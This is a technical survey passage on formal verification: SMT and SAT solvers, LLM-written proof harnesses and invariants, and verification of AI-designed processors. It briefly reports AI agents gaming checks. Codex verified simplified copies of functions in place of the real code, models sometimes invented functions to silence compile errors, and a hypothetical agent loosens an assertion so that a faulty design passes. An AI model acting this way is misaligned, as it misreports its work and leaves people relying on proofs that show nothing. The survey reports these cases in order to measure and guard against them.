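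More harnesses can also mean a lot of repeated work. Of 158 automatically generated harnesses for Hifitime, 57 exceeded the 60-second limit because Kani re-verified the same loop in every function that used it. Developers solved this by proving a contract (a precondition and a postcondition) for the function with the loop. Kani could then use the contract in place of that function's code.

### Harnesses and invariants written by language models

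Short, self-contained programs, such as those in the 2024 ESBMC study, may not need a separate harness. Code in a larger project needs more preparation, which several groups have done with language models.

*HarnessLLM* (Wang, Liu and Huang, 2026) starts from a Rust project's existing tests. A language model extracts the calls in each test and replaces fixed values with parameters. It then writes code that creates arbitrary values of the right types, using the project's public functions. Kani compiles the result, and the system returns any errors to the model. The system also checks whether the model has invented types or functions to make the errors disappear.

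HarnessLLM produced 294 harnesses from 494 tests in nine Rust libraries, taking 145 seconds each on average. All of them compiled, while Kani's own generator could produce harnesses for only 41% of the same cases. Kani may still be unable to finish the proof for a harness that compiles. HarnessLLM removes the tests' assertions about results, so its harnesses check only for memory errors and crashes. They exposed six real memory-safety bugs, five of which developers have fixed.

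*AutoSOUP*, by Amusuo, Le Lievre and colleagues (2026), also chooses the bounds and how much surrounding code to include. It starts with the file that contains the function, sets every loop bound to 1 and uses simple models for everything outside the file. It adds files as long as CBMC can still finish. If a loop could affect a memory error, a language model estimates the smallest bound that would expose the error. When CBMC reports a violation, the language model proposes an assumption that would rule it out, then examines the function's callers to see whether the assumption holds. If a caller can trigger the violation, AutoSOUP reports a bug.

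A conventional program controls this sequence and checks the model's changes. For example, it rejects a new bound if CBMC can no longer finish or if the proof covers less code.

Amusuo and colleagues restored known vulnerabilities to 57 functions and tested AutoSOUP on them. It produced valid harnesses for 93% of the functions, compared with 31.6% for Codex, an AI coding agent that received the goal and the success criteria but no procedure. Codex often failed to compile the real function and verified a simplified copy instead, so its proof could succeed without showing anything about the original code.

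AutoSOUP exposed 66.7% of the vulnerabilities, so a successful run does not guarantee that a function is safe. On 84 functions without known vulnerabilities, 91.7% of its harnesses were valid, but CBMC finished checking in only 76.2% of cases. AutoSOUP used GPT-5.3-Codex, which is no longer a leading model, so newer models may do better.

Language models can also propose invariants. *LLM-Assisted Bi-Approximate CHC Solving* (2026) cites several such projects since 2024, for both program loops and hardware induction proofs. Proposing invariants is safer to delegate than choosing assumptions, because the tool checks every proposed invariant and the proof fails if one is false or not inductive. A false assumption about the inputs can make a proof succeed by excluding the runs that contain the bug.

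The Kani team used an AI coding assistant to write specifications for the Hifitime library. A researcher chose the functions and reviewed the contracts, which the assistant wrote, checked with Kani and revised after each failure. The work produced 153 proofs about what the library computes and uncovered six bugs. One was a wrong sign in a function that converts durations to nanoseconds, and an existing test had recorded the wrong answer as correct.

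Three of the assistant's contracts failed at first. Two made the solver time out and one did not compile, and the assistant repaired all three in the same session. None of the failures came from a contract being too weak, a flaw Kani would not have detected.

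## SMT solvers and program verifiers

Program verifiers such as Dafny and Verus derive claims from annotated code and rely on an SMT solver to prove them. Problems arise when the solver can't prove a claim, or can no longer prove one after an unrelated edit.

### From an annotated loop to a solver query

This Dafny method doubles a number by repeated addition:

```
method Double(n: int) returns (s: int)
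  requires n >= 0
  ensures s == 2 * n
{
  s := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
    invariant s == 2 * i
  {
    s := s + 2;
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition and the `ensures` line is the postcondition. Dafny's `int` is a mathematical integer of any size, so nothing here can overflow. The verifier derives three claims from the loop:

```
start:  if n >= 0,
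        then 0 <= 0 <= n and 0 = 2*0
pass:   if 0 <= i <= n and s = 2*i and i < n,
        then 0 <= i+1 <= n and s+2 = 2*(i+1)
end:    if 0 <= i <= n and s = 2*i and i >= n,
        then s = 2*n
```

Dafny must also show that the loop ends. It does, because n − i shrinks with every pass and never falls below zero.

The verifier asks the SMT solver for a counterexample to each claim. For the last claim, the query is:

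```
0 <= i  and  i <= n  and  s = 2*i  and  i >= n  and  s != 2*n
```

No integers satisfy this, so the solver returns "unsat" and the verifier accepts the claim. If the solver finds integers that do, returns "unknown" or runs out of time, the verifier rejects the claim.

If the programmer had left out the first invariant, the solver could return the counterexample i = 1, n = 0, s = 2. The method never reaches this state, because the loop doesn't run when n is 0. The program would still be correct, but its annotations would no longer rule the state out.

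*KVERUS* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in a Verus function that searches a main list for a second list. The loop subtracts the second list's length from the main list's, and the result must not be negative. The function's precondition guaranteed this, but Verus checks a loop separately from the function around it, so the guarantee didn't apply inside the loop. The loop's invariant allowed a difference of −1, for example when the main list was empty and the second had one element. A language model repaired the proof by repeating the precondition in the invariant.

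### A SAT solver and its specialists

Most SMT solvers divide the work between a SAT solver and several theory solvers, each of which handles one kind of data. In this design, called DPLL(T), the SAT solver treats every comparison as a true/false variable and ignores what it means. It chooses values that satisfy the formula's logical structure, and the theory solvers check whether the comparisons can all have those values at once. If they can't, a theory solver returns a clause that rules out the combination, and the search continues as in clause learning.

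In the query for `Double`, the solver can rewrite s ≠ 2n as "s < 2n or s > 2n". Suppose the SAT solver first tries s < 2n. The arithmetic solver derives i = n from i ≤ n and i ≥ n, so s = 2i = 2n, which contradicts s < 2n. It returns a clause ruling out this combination of comparisons. The SAT solver then tries s > 2n, which fails for the same reason. No options remain, so the answer is "unsat".

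Theory solvers can also pass equalities to each other. If the arithmetic solver derives x = y, a second solver can derive f(x) = f(y), even with no other information about the function f.

Machine integers need different treatment because they wrap around. The usual method is bit-blasting, which turns the arithmetic into a circuit and the circuit into a SAT formula. A 32-bit number becomes 32 true/false variables, and an addition becomes a chain of 32 one-bit adders that pass a carry along. Multiplication needs a much larger circuit. The full product of two 32-bit numbers needs 1,024 one-bit products, and doubling the width to 64 bits raises that to 4,096.

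Bitwuzla, an SMT solver that specialises in machine arithmetic, postpones some of this work. Schreiber and colleagues explain that it can first replace multiplication and division with looser approximations. If the approximate formula has no solution, neither does the original. If the approximate formula does have a solution, Bitwuzla checks it against the real operations and adds detail to the approximation where they disagree. It handles arrays in much the same way.

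Whether a program's numbers are represented as integers or bit-vectors can decide whether a proof succeeds. *SCHWARZ* (Ke, Wu and Li, 2026) gives an example from interpolation: if t lies between 0 and d, and h is not negative, then t × h lies between 0 and d × h. For mathematical integers, this is a simple fact about multiplication. For bit-vectors, it becomes a statement about two multiplication circuits and all the ways their values could wrap around, which gives the solver little structure to work with. But using integers everywhere would be unsound, because some programs depend on wraparound.

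### Quantifiers and multiplication

A quantifier is a phrase such as "for every k". Specifications often need quantifiers, for example to state that every element of an array is smaller than the next. The solver can't try every `k`, so it tries particular values. Each quantified statement has a trigger, a pattern such as `a[k]`. When a matching term appears in the query, the solver adds a copy of the statement with that value in place of `k`. Donaldson points out that this method, called E-matching, is incomplete and depends on the exact form of the query. If the proof needs `a[7]` and no such term appears, the solver may never try `k = 7`.

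A trigger can also make the solver add facts endlessly. For example, the statement "for every x, f(x) < f(x + 1)" might have f(x) as its trigger. If the query mentions f(0), the solver adds f(0) < f(1). That new fact mentions f(1), so the solver adds f(1) < f(2), and so on.

Nonlinear arithmetic, in which variables multiply each other, is fundamentally harder than linear arithmetic. Solvers can in principle decide any linear integer formula, though sometimes slowly. But mathematicians proved in 1970 that no algorithm can always tell whether an equation with products of integer variables has a solution. Even very short formulas can be hard. Mathematicians didn't find integers satisfying x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 until 2019, and each integer has 17 digits.

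The products in programs are usually simpler, but solvers still need help with them. CortenMM, the memory-management module of the Rust operating-system kernel Asterinas, numbers memory pages by their position in a tree. The proof that a child page gets a valid number has to invoke the lemma that (offset + 1) × size equals offset × size + size. This is elementary algebra, but Liu and colleagues' system still had to find the lemma and insert it.

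### What the competitions measure

The annual SMT Competition gives solvers up to 20 minutes for each formula. For bit-vector formulas without quantifiers, the 2025 winner solved 10,523 of 10,703 (98%), according to SMT-COMP (2025). Formulas with quantifiers were harder. The best solver solved 952 of 1,040 (92%) in SMT-COMP's *BV (Single Query Track)* (2025). In SMT-COMP's *AUFBV (Single Query Track)* (2025), where the formulas may also contain arrays and unknown functions, the best solver solved 528 of 761 (69%).

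No solver was best at everything. cvc5 solved more formulas than Bitwuzla on the first of those two quantified sets (952 to 839) but far fewer on the second (214 to 528). An engineer who picks the wrong solver for a project could therefore miss more than half the proofs that another solver would find.

Progress on the easier category is slow, partly because so little is left to solve. The 2024 winner solved 10,489 formulas (SMT-COMP, *QF_BV (Single Query Track)*, 2024). The 2025 winner, a modified version of Bitwuzla, solved 34 more than that and 38 more than the version it was based on. Since 2026, a derived solver must improve on the original's score by at least 10% to win a category. The 2026 contest also uses fewer formulas, because the 2025 contest took almost ten years of processor time (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP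 2026)*, 2026).

A separate parallel track uses harder formulas. In 2025, STP-Parti-Bitwuzla, which splits each problem into parts, won the category for bit-vectors without quantifiers by solving 27 of 46 formulas, and ordinary Bitwuzla came second with 21, according to SMT-COMP. In 2026, Bitwuzllob, which connects Bitwuzla to the parallel SAT engine Mallob, won this category. SAtRes, the group behind Mallob, reports that its margin on 64 cores was wide, but that this was the only category in which Bitwuzllob met enough competitors.

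Schreiber and colleagues tested Bitwuzllob on much larger machines, with five minutes for each formula. They deliberately included many hard formulas. The table shows how many were solved, and the one-core column gives the results for ordinary Bitwuzla.

| Kind of formula | Formulas | 1 core | 48 cores | 192 cores | 768 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-vectors | 155 | 40 | 109 | 118 | 122 |
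| Floating-point numbers | 73 | 38 | 51 | 55 | 55 |
| Bit-vectors with quantifiers | 109 | 43 | 50 | 56 | 54 |
| Bit-vectors, arrays and functions with quantifiers | 151 | 51 | 48 | 47 | 51 |

For plain bit-vectors, 48 cores nearly tripled the number of solved formulas, but another 720 cores added only 13. On the formulas in the last row, which are closest to what program verifiers produce, 768 cores solved exactly as many as one core. Bitwuzla itself runs on one core and sends out its SAT queries one at a time, so extra cores help only when a single query is hard. With quantifiers, much of the difficulty is in choosing which values to try. Extra cores can still help with some quantified formulas. On floating-point formulas with quantifiers, 48 cores raised the number solved from 42 to 102 out of 153.

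### A billion small queries a day

Many useful queries are far from these limits. In *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale*, Amazon's Michael Whalen reports that the company's cloud division uses SAT and SMT solvers more than a billion times a day, or about 11,600 times a second.

Much of this volume comes from Zelkova, a system that checks access policies, the rules for who may use which data. SoS-VO's *Zelkova*, the summary of a talk, explains that the system translates a policy and a question about it into an SMT query and passes the query to several solvers. To check whether strangers can read a certain folder, for example, the solvers search for a request to read it that comes from someone who hasn't logged in and that the policy would allow. If no such request exists, the folder is private.

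Amazon's Zelkova went from about a thousand queries a day to a billion in five years, doubling roughly every three months. That is faster than any estimate of the growth in AI-generated code. Amazon reached this scale partly because its customers didn't have to write specifications, since almost everyone with a private folder wants the same property proved about it. Each policy is also a separate problem, so Amazon could meet the demand by adding machines.

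Whalen contrasts the security queries, which solvers must answer in real time, with large queries about code and hardware that are at the limits of what current solvers can do. A billion policy checks a day is therefore weak evidence of how many programs Amazon could verify.

### Proofs that stop working

Amazon has also used Dafny heavily and ran into solver instability with it. When a solver is unstable, a proof that used to succeed can fail or time out after a change that doesn't affect its meaning, such as renaming a variable or reordering assertions. These changes can alter which option the solver tries first and which quantified statements it expands, and unlucky early choices can lead to a search that never finishes.

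Donaldson cites several reports from Amazon. Code in production projects stopped verifying after small, seemingly unrelated edits, and the company named this as one reason Dafny's adoption had suffered. Engineers who built a verified engine for authorizing requests to Amazon's cloud services found that this brittleness grew with the codebase until it delayed deployments.

A failure rate that a small team would hardly notice can interrupt almost every release of a large system. Suppose every query has a 0.1% chance of failing after an unrelated change, independently of the others. If a project has N queries, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.999^N, which is 10% for 100 queries, 63% for 1,000 and over 99% for 5,000. Real failures aren't independent, and verifiers can skip code that a change doesn't touch, but the risk still rises as a project grows.

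Researchers can measure instability by taking a query that the solver proves, making many equivalent versions, and counting how many the solver still proves. The tool Mariposa does this by renaming symbols, shuffling assertions and changing the solver's random seed. If only some versions succeed, that is a warning of instability, even if the version in the project is one of them.

Programmers usually respond by writing out more of the proof. *Towards Performance Interfaces for SMT Solvers* (Candea, Cebeci and Pit-Claudel, 2024) describes the result as more annotations and less automation, which defeats much of the purpose of using a solver. Amazon has published advice on structuring Dafny code to reduce the risk.

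Another remedy is context pruning, which removes facts irrelevant to the claim before the query reaches the solver. A verifier tends to include every definition and lemma that might matter, and each one gives the solver more to try. Pruning can't make a false claim provable, because it only removes assumptions. At worst, it removes a fact the proof needs, and the proof fails.

It's not clear how far such fixes can go. Many researchers have treated instability as an unavoidable result of using solvers on undecidable problems. Others suspect, based on case studies of 11 unstable queries, that the cause is often an ordinary engineering fault in the solver, which its developers could repair.

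### Agents that steer the solver

Donaldson expects AI to deal with some of this brittleness, but not to overcome state explosion. When an update breaks a proof, an agent could adjust the solver's options, the invariants and the triggers until the proof works again.

SCHWARZ, the system by Ke and colleagues, is a good test of both halves of this view. It has a language model, GPT-5.5, write the annotations for a C or Rust program. If the solver can't prove a claim, the language model receives that claim, the facts available at that point in the program, and the solver's input file. It can then propose an intermediate lemma. SCHWARZ first checks whether the lemma would be enough to prove the claim, and then whether the lemma follows from the known facts. The language model also gets written advice on which kind of arithmetic suits which problem. Time limits are short, often 10 to 20 seconds,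 because a well-posed step usually takes milliseconds and little can be learned from a long wait about what went wrong.

In one C program, a loop computes cubes by addition. The agent found the right invariant, but every solver timed out on the final assertion. The assertion contained the product `6 * a`, where `a` had a small integer type that C widens before multiplying. The solvers had to handle this conversion and the algebra of cubes at the same time. SCHWARZ separated the two with a lemma stating that the product had the same value in 64-bit arithmetic and that nothing overflowed. The final assertion was then proved.

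SCHWARZ solved 915 of 1,000 C programs, averaging 1,427 lines, from a software verification competition. CPAchecker, the verifier that had won that category, solved 601. Every answer SCHWARZ accepted was correct, because it accepts "safe" only with a proof and "unsafe" only with an input that triggers the fault. Without verification tools, SCHWARZ's language model classified 981 programs correctly, but it also called ten faulty programs safe, and its answers gave no way to identify them.

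Ke and colleagues then switched off parts of the system and ran it on all 1,475 of their tasks, which also included smaller C programs and Rust code. The full version solved 1,367. Without the advice on arithmetic it solved 1,301, without the local lemmas 1,146, and without either 1,081. Every version used the same language model, so the difference of 286 tasks came from helping the model identify and repair what the solver had difficulty with. This supports the first half of Donaldson's view, although the experiment measured new proofs, not repairs of old ones.

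Only 13 of the 85 unsolved C programs ran out of time, which suggests that state explosion was not the main obstacle. Across all the tasks, about 80% of the failures came from gaps in the system's model of the language, such as missing definitions for the square-root and tangent functions. People or AI agents can fill such gaps. However, each task could take up to four hours on eight cores, and competition programs are far smaller than most commercial systems.

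Code spread over many files is also harder to verify because a model can't use a lemma it has no information about. A typical proof in CortenMM used about 14 lemmas. Liu and colleagues' KVerus system maps the dependencies between definitions and keeps a searchable collection of a project's lemmas, each with a plain-English description. With the older model Claude Sonnet 4.0, it proved 80.2% of 313 single-file tasks in Verus. On 359 tasks from larger projects, it proved 51.0%, while the same model given only repeated error messages from Verus proved 4.5%.

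KVerus also verified 23 functions in CortenMM that previously had no proofs, and the project's developers accepted the code. The CortenMM team had to adapt the proofs to new versions of Verus eight times in six months. When a 2025 release began to require explicit arguments that loops end, an earlier tool, AutoVerus, went from solving 234 single-file tasks to solving 178. KVerus, which looks up the current documentation, went from 254 to 251. It had dropped to 217 on a version in between, so looking up the documentation did not always prevent a large drop.

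How much a model can prove also depends on the verifier. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same 77 textbook algorithms, with equivalent specifications, in several languages. GPT-5.3 Codex produced a verified and faithful implementation for 43% of them in Dafny but only 12% in Verus, where the code must also satisfy Rust's strict rules about memory. Newer models would probably do better, but red-black trees and graph algorithms need invariants about a whole data structure, which are harder to find than facts about a single loop.

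### An SMT solver written by a language model

AI can also write the solver. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had the coding agent Claude Code build a solver for formulas about equality and unknown functions, and wrote no code themselves. The agent connected the solver to CaDiCaL, an existing human-written SAT solver. With a limit of three minutes per formula, the new solver solved 7,468 of the standard benchmarks, compared with 7,500 for Z3 and 7,494 for cvc5. Formulas of this kind are among the simplest for SMT solvers, and Z3 and cvc5 also handle many other kinds of data.

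The agent made some odd mistakes in writing the solver. The first version ignored "and" and "or", and a later one did not treat t = t as always true. Janota and Olšák had the agent generate random formulas and compare the solver's answers with those of an established solver, which exposed many of the bugs. They also asked for a Lean proof whenever the solver reported that a formula had no solution ("unsat"). Lean accepted only 285 of 4,169 such proofs. Most of the others failed or ran out of time, though none was found to prove something false. The evidence for most of the "unsat" answers is therefore that they agree with those of other solvers.

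One episode complicates Donaldson's point about state spaces. Some benchmarks describe a chain in which each element equals the next by one of two routes:

```
(x1 = y1 and y1 = x2)  or  (x1 = z1 and z1 = x2)
(x2 = y2 and y2 = x3)  or  (x2 = z2 and z2 = x3)
...
first element != last element
```

A person sees at once that x1 = x2 whichever route is true, so all the x's in the chain are equal and the last line is impossible. But a basic DPLL(T) solver works only with comparisons that occur in the formula, and x1 = x2 isn't one of them. It has to try all 2^n combinations of routes for n links, or about 10^15 for 50 links.

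Janota and Olšák described the pattern to the agent and asked for a way around it. The agent wrote a step that finds equalities that follow from both routes and adds them to the formula before the search begins. The solver then finished these problems instantly. All 2^n combinations still exist, as Donaldson would expect, but the solver no longer has to try them all. The lemma about `6 * a` did something similar for the program with cubes.

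This kind of help is possible only when a short argument exists and a person or model recognises it. Here, two experts had already identified the problem and knew that preprocessing might solve it. If all of a formula's proofs in a given proof system are enormous, even a better model can't find a short one in that system, and the solver still has to search.

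## Verifying chip designs

A chip design goes through many versions before manufacture. Engineers write RTL, a synthesis tool translates it into a netlist (a list of logic gates and their connections), and other tools make the netlist faster or smaller and arrange it on the chip. Engineers use formal tools to check that these versions behave identically and that the RTL has particular properties. For processors, they also use formal tools to check that the design carries out every instruction as specified.

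### Equivalence and property checking

An equivalence checker joins two versions of a circuit into one, called a miter, which gives both versions the same inputs and outputs true only when their results differ. For example, a synthesis tool might replace "(x and not y) or (y and not x)" with "(x or y) and not (x and y)". A SAT solver finds that no values of x and y make the miter's output true, which proves that the two are equivalent. If both versions have the same registers, the checker can match each register to its counterpart and compare only the logic between registers, without unrolling the circuit over time.

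Large circuits need a further step called SAT sweeping, which *ReVEAL* (2025) describes. The tool simulates both circuits and looks for internal wires whose values have matched throughout the simulation. Working from the inputs towards the outputs, it proves each match with a SAT solver and merges the two wires. Each merge simplifies the next query. SAT sweeping works well if synthesis has left much of the original structure in place.

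Property checking examines a single version. Suppose units A and B share a memory, and an arbiter decides which of them may use it. An engineer could write two assertions in SystemVerilog, a common language for RTL:

```
assert property (@(posedge clk) !(grant_a && grant_b));
assert property (@(posedge clk) request_a |-> ##[1:3] grant_a);
```

One property might state that an arbiter never grants access to two units at once, and another that unit A gets access one to three clock cycles after each request. A formal verification tool looks for violations with bounded model checking and tries to rule them out with methods such as k-induction and IC3. Before it starts, it discards all logic that can't affect the property. The remaining logic, called the property's "cone of influence", can be far smaller than the chip, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Formal Verification Fundamentals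 Remain Non-Negotiable In The New Verification Revolution*.

Hardware suits formal verification because a circuit has a fixed number of registers, so its state space is finite, although often enormous. The clock also divides its behaviour into identical steps. A typical program is harder to model because it can request more memory as it runs and use recursion. Mistakes in hardware also cost more, because a chip company may have to manufacture a new version, while a software company can send out a correction the same day.

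### Why multipliers are hard

Many of these tools fail on multipliers, even though a multiplier's specification is a single line. Two multipliers may add up the same one-bit products in different orders. Their outputs always match, but few of their internal wires do, so there is little for SAT sweeping to merge.

Green and colleagues included such problems in their tests of AI-written SAT solvers. Most compared two 16-bit multipliers. Neither the competition winners nor the specialist solvers solved any of the four formulas that the researchers held back for validation. A simulation program could try all 4.3 billion input pairs of a 16-bit multiplier within minutes, but a 64-bit multiplier has 2^128 pairs, too many to try. There are also theoretical obstacles. Resolution has short proofs that xy = yx for multiplication circuits, but *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution*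 (2026) shows that it has no short proofs that (xy)z = x(yz).

Computer algebra avoids much of this difficulty by treating the circuit as arithmetic. Each gate becomes a polynomial whose variables are 0 or 1, so "x and y" becomes xy, and "x xor y" becomes x + y − 2xy. A half adder, which adds two bits, produces a sum bit s = x + y − 2xy and a carry bit c = xy. The products cancel in 2c + s, leaving x + y.

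Here is the proof for a multiplier with two-bit inputs, a and b:

```
circuit:
  s0       = a0*b0
  (c1, s1) = half adder of a0*b1 and a1*b0
  (s3, s2) = half adder of a1*b1 and c1

value of the output:
  s0 + 2*s1 + 4*s2 + 8*s3
    = s0 + 2*s1 + 4*(a1*b1 + c1)
    = s0 + 2*(a0*b1 + a1*b0) + 4*a1*b1
    = (a0 + 2*a1) * (b0 + 2*b1)
```

The tool works backwards from the output and replaces one adder at a time. The last line is the product of the two inputs, so the circuit is correct.

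The method is harder to apply when a synthesis tool has optimised the multiplier, because the tool rearranges gates across the boundaries between adders to make the circuit faster or smaller. The algebra tool can then no longer replace 2c + s with x + y and has to substitute gate by gate, so the number of terms can grow enormously before they cancel. *Arisca* (2026) calls this growth a major obstacle to scaling and adds that industry still makes limited use of the method.

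When a synthesis tool optimises a multiplier, it obscures the circuit's structure, which two methods try to recover. *BoolE* (2025) rewrites the optimised circuit to recover the adders. For one family of multipliers, this made the check 2,825 times as fast at 24 bits. It also let the verification tool check multipliers of up to 128 bits, whereas those above 24 bits had previously exceeded the 72-hour limit. *ReVEAL* identifies which standard designs the multiplier came from, selects a template that engineers have already verified, and uses SAT to compare the multiplier with the template.

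### The existing workload

Chip companies were struggling with verification before AI agents began to design processors. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that verification took about half of project time and that most projects were late. Siemens, which sells chip-design software, ran the survey with the Wilson Research Group. Of the 604 participants, 320 worked on custom chips and the rest on FPGAs.

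Only 5% of the custom-chip respondents in Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version was good enough for production. The share was 14.4% in 2024 and had stayed at around 30% for years before that, but the figures from before 2024 aren't strictly comparable. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) explains that the survey began recruiting participants differently in 2024, which seems to have brought in more people responsible for whole systems.

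These figures don't show that RTL verification got worse, because respondents also blamed firmware, power, timing and security for new versions. Harry Foster, Siemens' chief scientist for verification, warns against looking for a single cause. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) points out that a chip can satisfy all its formal properties and still fail when its hardware and software interact under real conditions.

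SemiWiki's *An Enduring Growth Challenge for Formal Verification* cites an edition of the survey in which 30–35% of designs used formal tools. About half of that use came through ready-made "apps", which run a fixed set of checks so engineers don't have to write their own properties. Siemens' *Part 11* reports that about 32% of designs already used formal tools in 2012, so adoption seems to have grown slowly.

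AI has spread faster, with 82.8% of survey respondents using it in verification beyond trial projects in 2026, mostly for debugging, writing tests and measuring how much of the design the tests covered. But only 9% described it as broadly integrated into their verification work. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) notes that the question also counted older machine-learning methods.

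### The 2025 model checking competition

The Hardware Model Checking Competition measures how well automatic tools prove or refute properties of circuits. In 2025, each tool had an hour per problem on a machine with 16 cores and 120 gigabytes of memory. The organisers had removed problems that every entrant could solve within ten seconds. Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025), in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025*, give these results:

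| Track | Problems | Winner | Solved by winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, individual bits | 330 | rIC3 | 274 (83%) |
| Safety, bit-vectors | 330 | rIC3 | 267 (81%) |
| Safety, bit-vectors and arrays | 310 | Pono | 165 (53%) |
| Liveness, individual bits | 264 | nuXmv | 220 (83%) |

Safety problems concern whether a bad state can occur, and liveness problems concern whether something must eventually happen. The first two tracks used the same 330 problems in different formats.

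Together, the tools failed to solve 86 of the 594 bit-level problems and 171 of the 640 problems with bit-vectors or arrays. One tool, rIC3, left only 63 of the bit-vector problems unsolved, so at least 108 of the 171 involved arrays. Designers use arrays to model memories, and even a small memory of 1,024 32-bit words adds 32,768 bits of state.

The organisers also ran a 2020 version of Superprove, a winner of earlier competitions. It solved 255 of the bit-level safety problems, and the 2025 winner solved 19 more, or 7%. As with SAT solvers, the count doesn't show how much faster the tools became on easier problems. But it provides no evidence that automatic model checking is improving quickly enough to handle a rapid increase in difficult designs.

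### Splitting up a processor proof

Engineers can verify larger designs by dividing the proof into parts that the tools can finish. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a small 32-bit processor that Microsoft designed for embedded devices. The processor replaces ordinary pointers with capabilities, which are memory addresses with bounds and permissions attached. A program may narrow a capability's bounds but must never be able to widen them.

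The researchers proved that the processor reads and writes memory exactly as its instruction-set specification requires, for runs of any length. The specification was already written in Sail, a language for describing what each instruction does. They built a compiler to translate it into SystemVerilog for use in a commercial model checker. In an earlier project, manual translation had taken so long that it limited what the team could verify.

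The main proof has a separate part for each type of instruction. A processor works on several instructions at once, and each may change different registers at different times. When an instruction finishes its execute stage, the verification code calculates the result that the Sail specification requires. It carries this result alongside the instruction and compares it with each change the processor makes.

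Even if each instruction is correct, something could corrupt a register between instructions. The team therefore proved that each instruction starts from the state that Sail specified at the end of the previous one. Given a matching initial state, all later states match too. They also proved that the processor always reaches the next comparison eventually, because otherwise any error after the last comparison would go undetected.

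Other parts needed invariants. The processor compresses each capability's bounds to save space, and stores them with a few precalculated bits that help decompress them. Many proofs depend on those bits being correct everywhere in the processor, but the model checker could not quickly prove this in one step. The researchers instead showed that each block starts with correct capabilities, and that if its inputs and stored capabilities are correct, so are its outputs and the capabilities it stores next. Most of these proofs took almost no time, and the longest took about two minutes.

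Slow memory responses caused a similar problem. The team assumed that memory responds within ten clock cycles, but checking every possible delay was still slow. They added copies of the memory unit to the verification code and proved that if the response arrived in the current cycle, the result would be correct. The model checker could prove this one cycle at a time, whatever the maximum delay.

People did most of the work of finding the invariants. They examined counterexamples from failed k-induction proofs, worked out why the real processor could never reach the states in them, and wrote invariants to exclude those states. AI could save the most human time here, since the model checker would reject any false invariant it proposed.

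The project found around 30 bugs, four of which let a program widen its access to memory. One was an overflow much like the one in Java's binary search. The processor subtracted the size of a memory access from the capability's upper bound. If the bound was 0 and the access was four bytes, the result wrapped around to almost 2^32, and addresses outside the bounds passed the check. Another bug occurred only when a program jumped to a forbidden address, the memory responded slowly and an interrupt arrived before the response. The design was still at an early stage, so ordinary testing would probably have found some of the bugs.

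Ploix and colleagues did not attempt complete proofs for the multiplication and division instructions, which raise the same difficulties with multipliers described earlier. They also left out debug mode, memory bus errors and some special registers. The proof covers what the processor does, not how long it takes, so it could not reveal a timing weakness that another group found in the same design. For larger processors, Arm engineers using a related method obtained only bounded proofs.

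### Processors designed by AI agents

In 2025, language models still needed considerable help to design whole processors. *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, 2025) describes an agent that divided a 32-bit processor into components and wrote the RTL and tests for each. Engineers guided the agent, especially in debugging and synthesis.

By March 2026, an agent could turn a requirements document into a finished chip layout. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave their agent 219 words of requirements for a processor that uses RISC-V, an open instruction set. In 12 hours, it produced several versions that met their timing targets at 1.48 GHz, with a benchmark score roughly equal to that of a 2011 Intel Celeron. The agent wrote its own testbench, the code that feeds inputs to a simulated design and checks its outputs. A later version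 of the system built an AI accelerator in 80 hours, according to a title cited in *CHIA* (2026).

*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) describes a project in which a person set the goals and suggested directions while agents, including Claude Opus 5.5, extended a simple RISC-V core. The agents that did the detailed work ran 115 simulations, built 40 versions for an FPGA and ran four tests on the physical board. *From Seed to BLOOM* (2026) applies agents to out-of-order processors, which rearrange instructions to save time and are much harder to verify.

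Simulations and board tests show that a processor runs the chosen programs correctly, but not how it handles other combinations of instructions, delays and interrupts, which is where some of the worst CHERIoT-Ibex bugs were. If the same agent writes the design and the testbench, it may also misread a requirement the same way in both.

Agents can write assertions as well, but an assertion that passes may be worthless. In the arbiter example, suppose a faulty design takes four cycles to grant access. An agent that infers the requirement from the RTL might change the limit from three cycles to four, and the tool would then prove that the design meets the wrong limit. An assertion about a request that can never occur would also pass. A benchmark therefore has to measure whether assertions express the intended requirement and detect faults, as well as whether they compile and pass. Researchers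 are developing such tests, including SVAEval, a framework by Shih, Cho and colleagues for evaluating language models that write SystemVerilog assertions (in *Proceedings of the 26th Conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design*, Dutertre and Könighofer, 2026).

### Does verification save work?

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) argues that machine verification saves work when AI writes the designs and proofs. Agents produce them quickly but make many mistakes, and one person can't review everything. If a proof checker rejects every invalid proof, that person only has to decide what to build and check that the theorems state the right thing.

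Hickey, a formal-methods specialist, ran five Claude agents on consumer subscriptions for five weeks. The agents produced a large body of formal mathematics and, in the last seven days, a verified compiler, a small operating layer and a RISC-V processor design. Hickey read none of the proofs and wrote none of the RTL, and submitted the design to Tiny Tapeout, a service that puts many small designs on one chip.

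Only part of the hardware came with Lean proofs. The version submitted on 10 August had 902 flip-flops, each storing one bit, which is fewer than the 992 bits in the 31 writable registers of a standard 32-bit RISC-V processor. Of the 902, 288 (32%) belonged to circuits generated from designs that Lean had checked, and agents had written the RTL for the other 614. In a later revision, the Lean-derived circuits made up 12.9% of the logic cells. They handle multiplication, addition and data transfer, while agents wrote the processor core directly.

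Hickey's agents wrote the design in Verilog, a hardware language, and SAT-based equivalence checks covered the steps from that code to the final netlist. The checks show that synthesis preserved the code's behaviour, but not that this behaviour was correct. No chip exists yet, and delivery is expected in May 2027.

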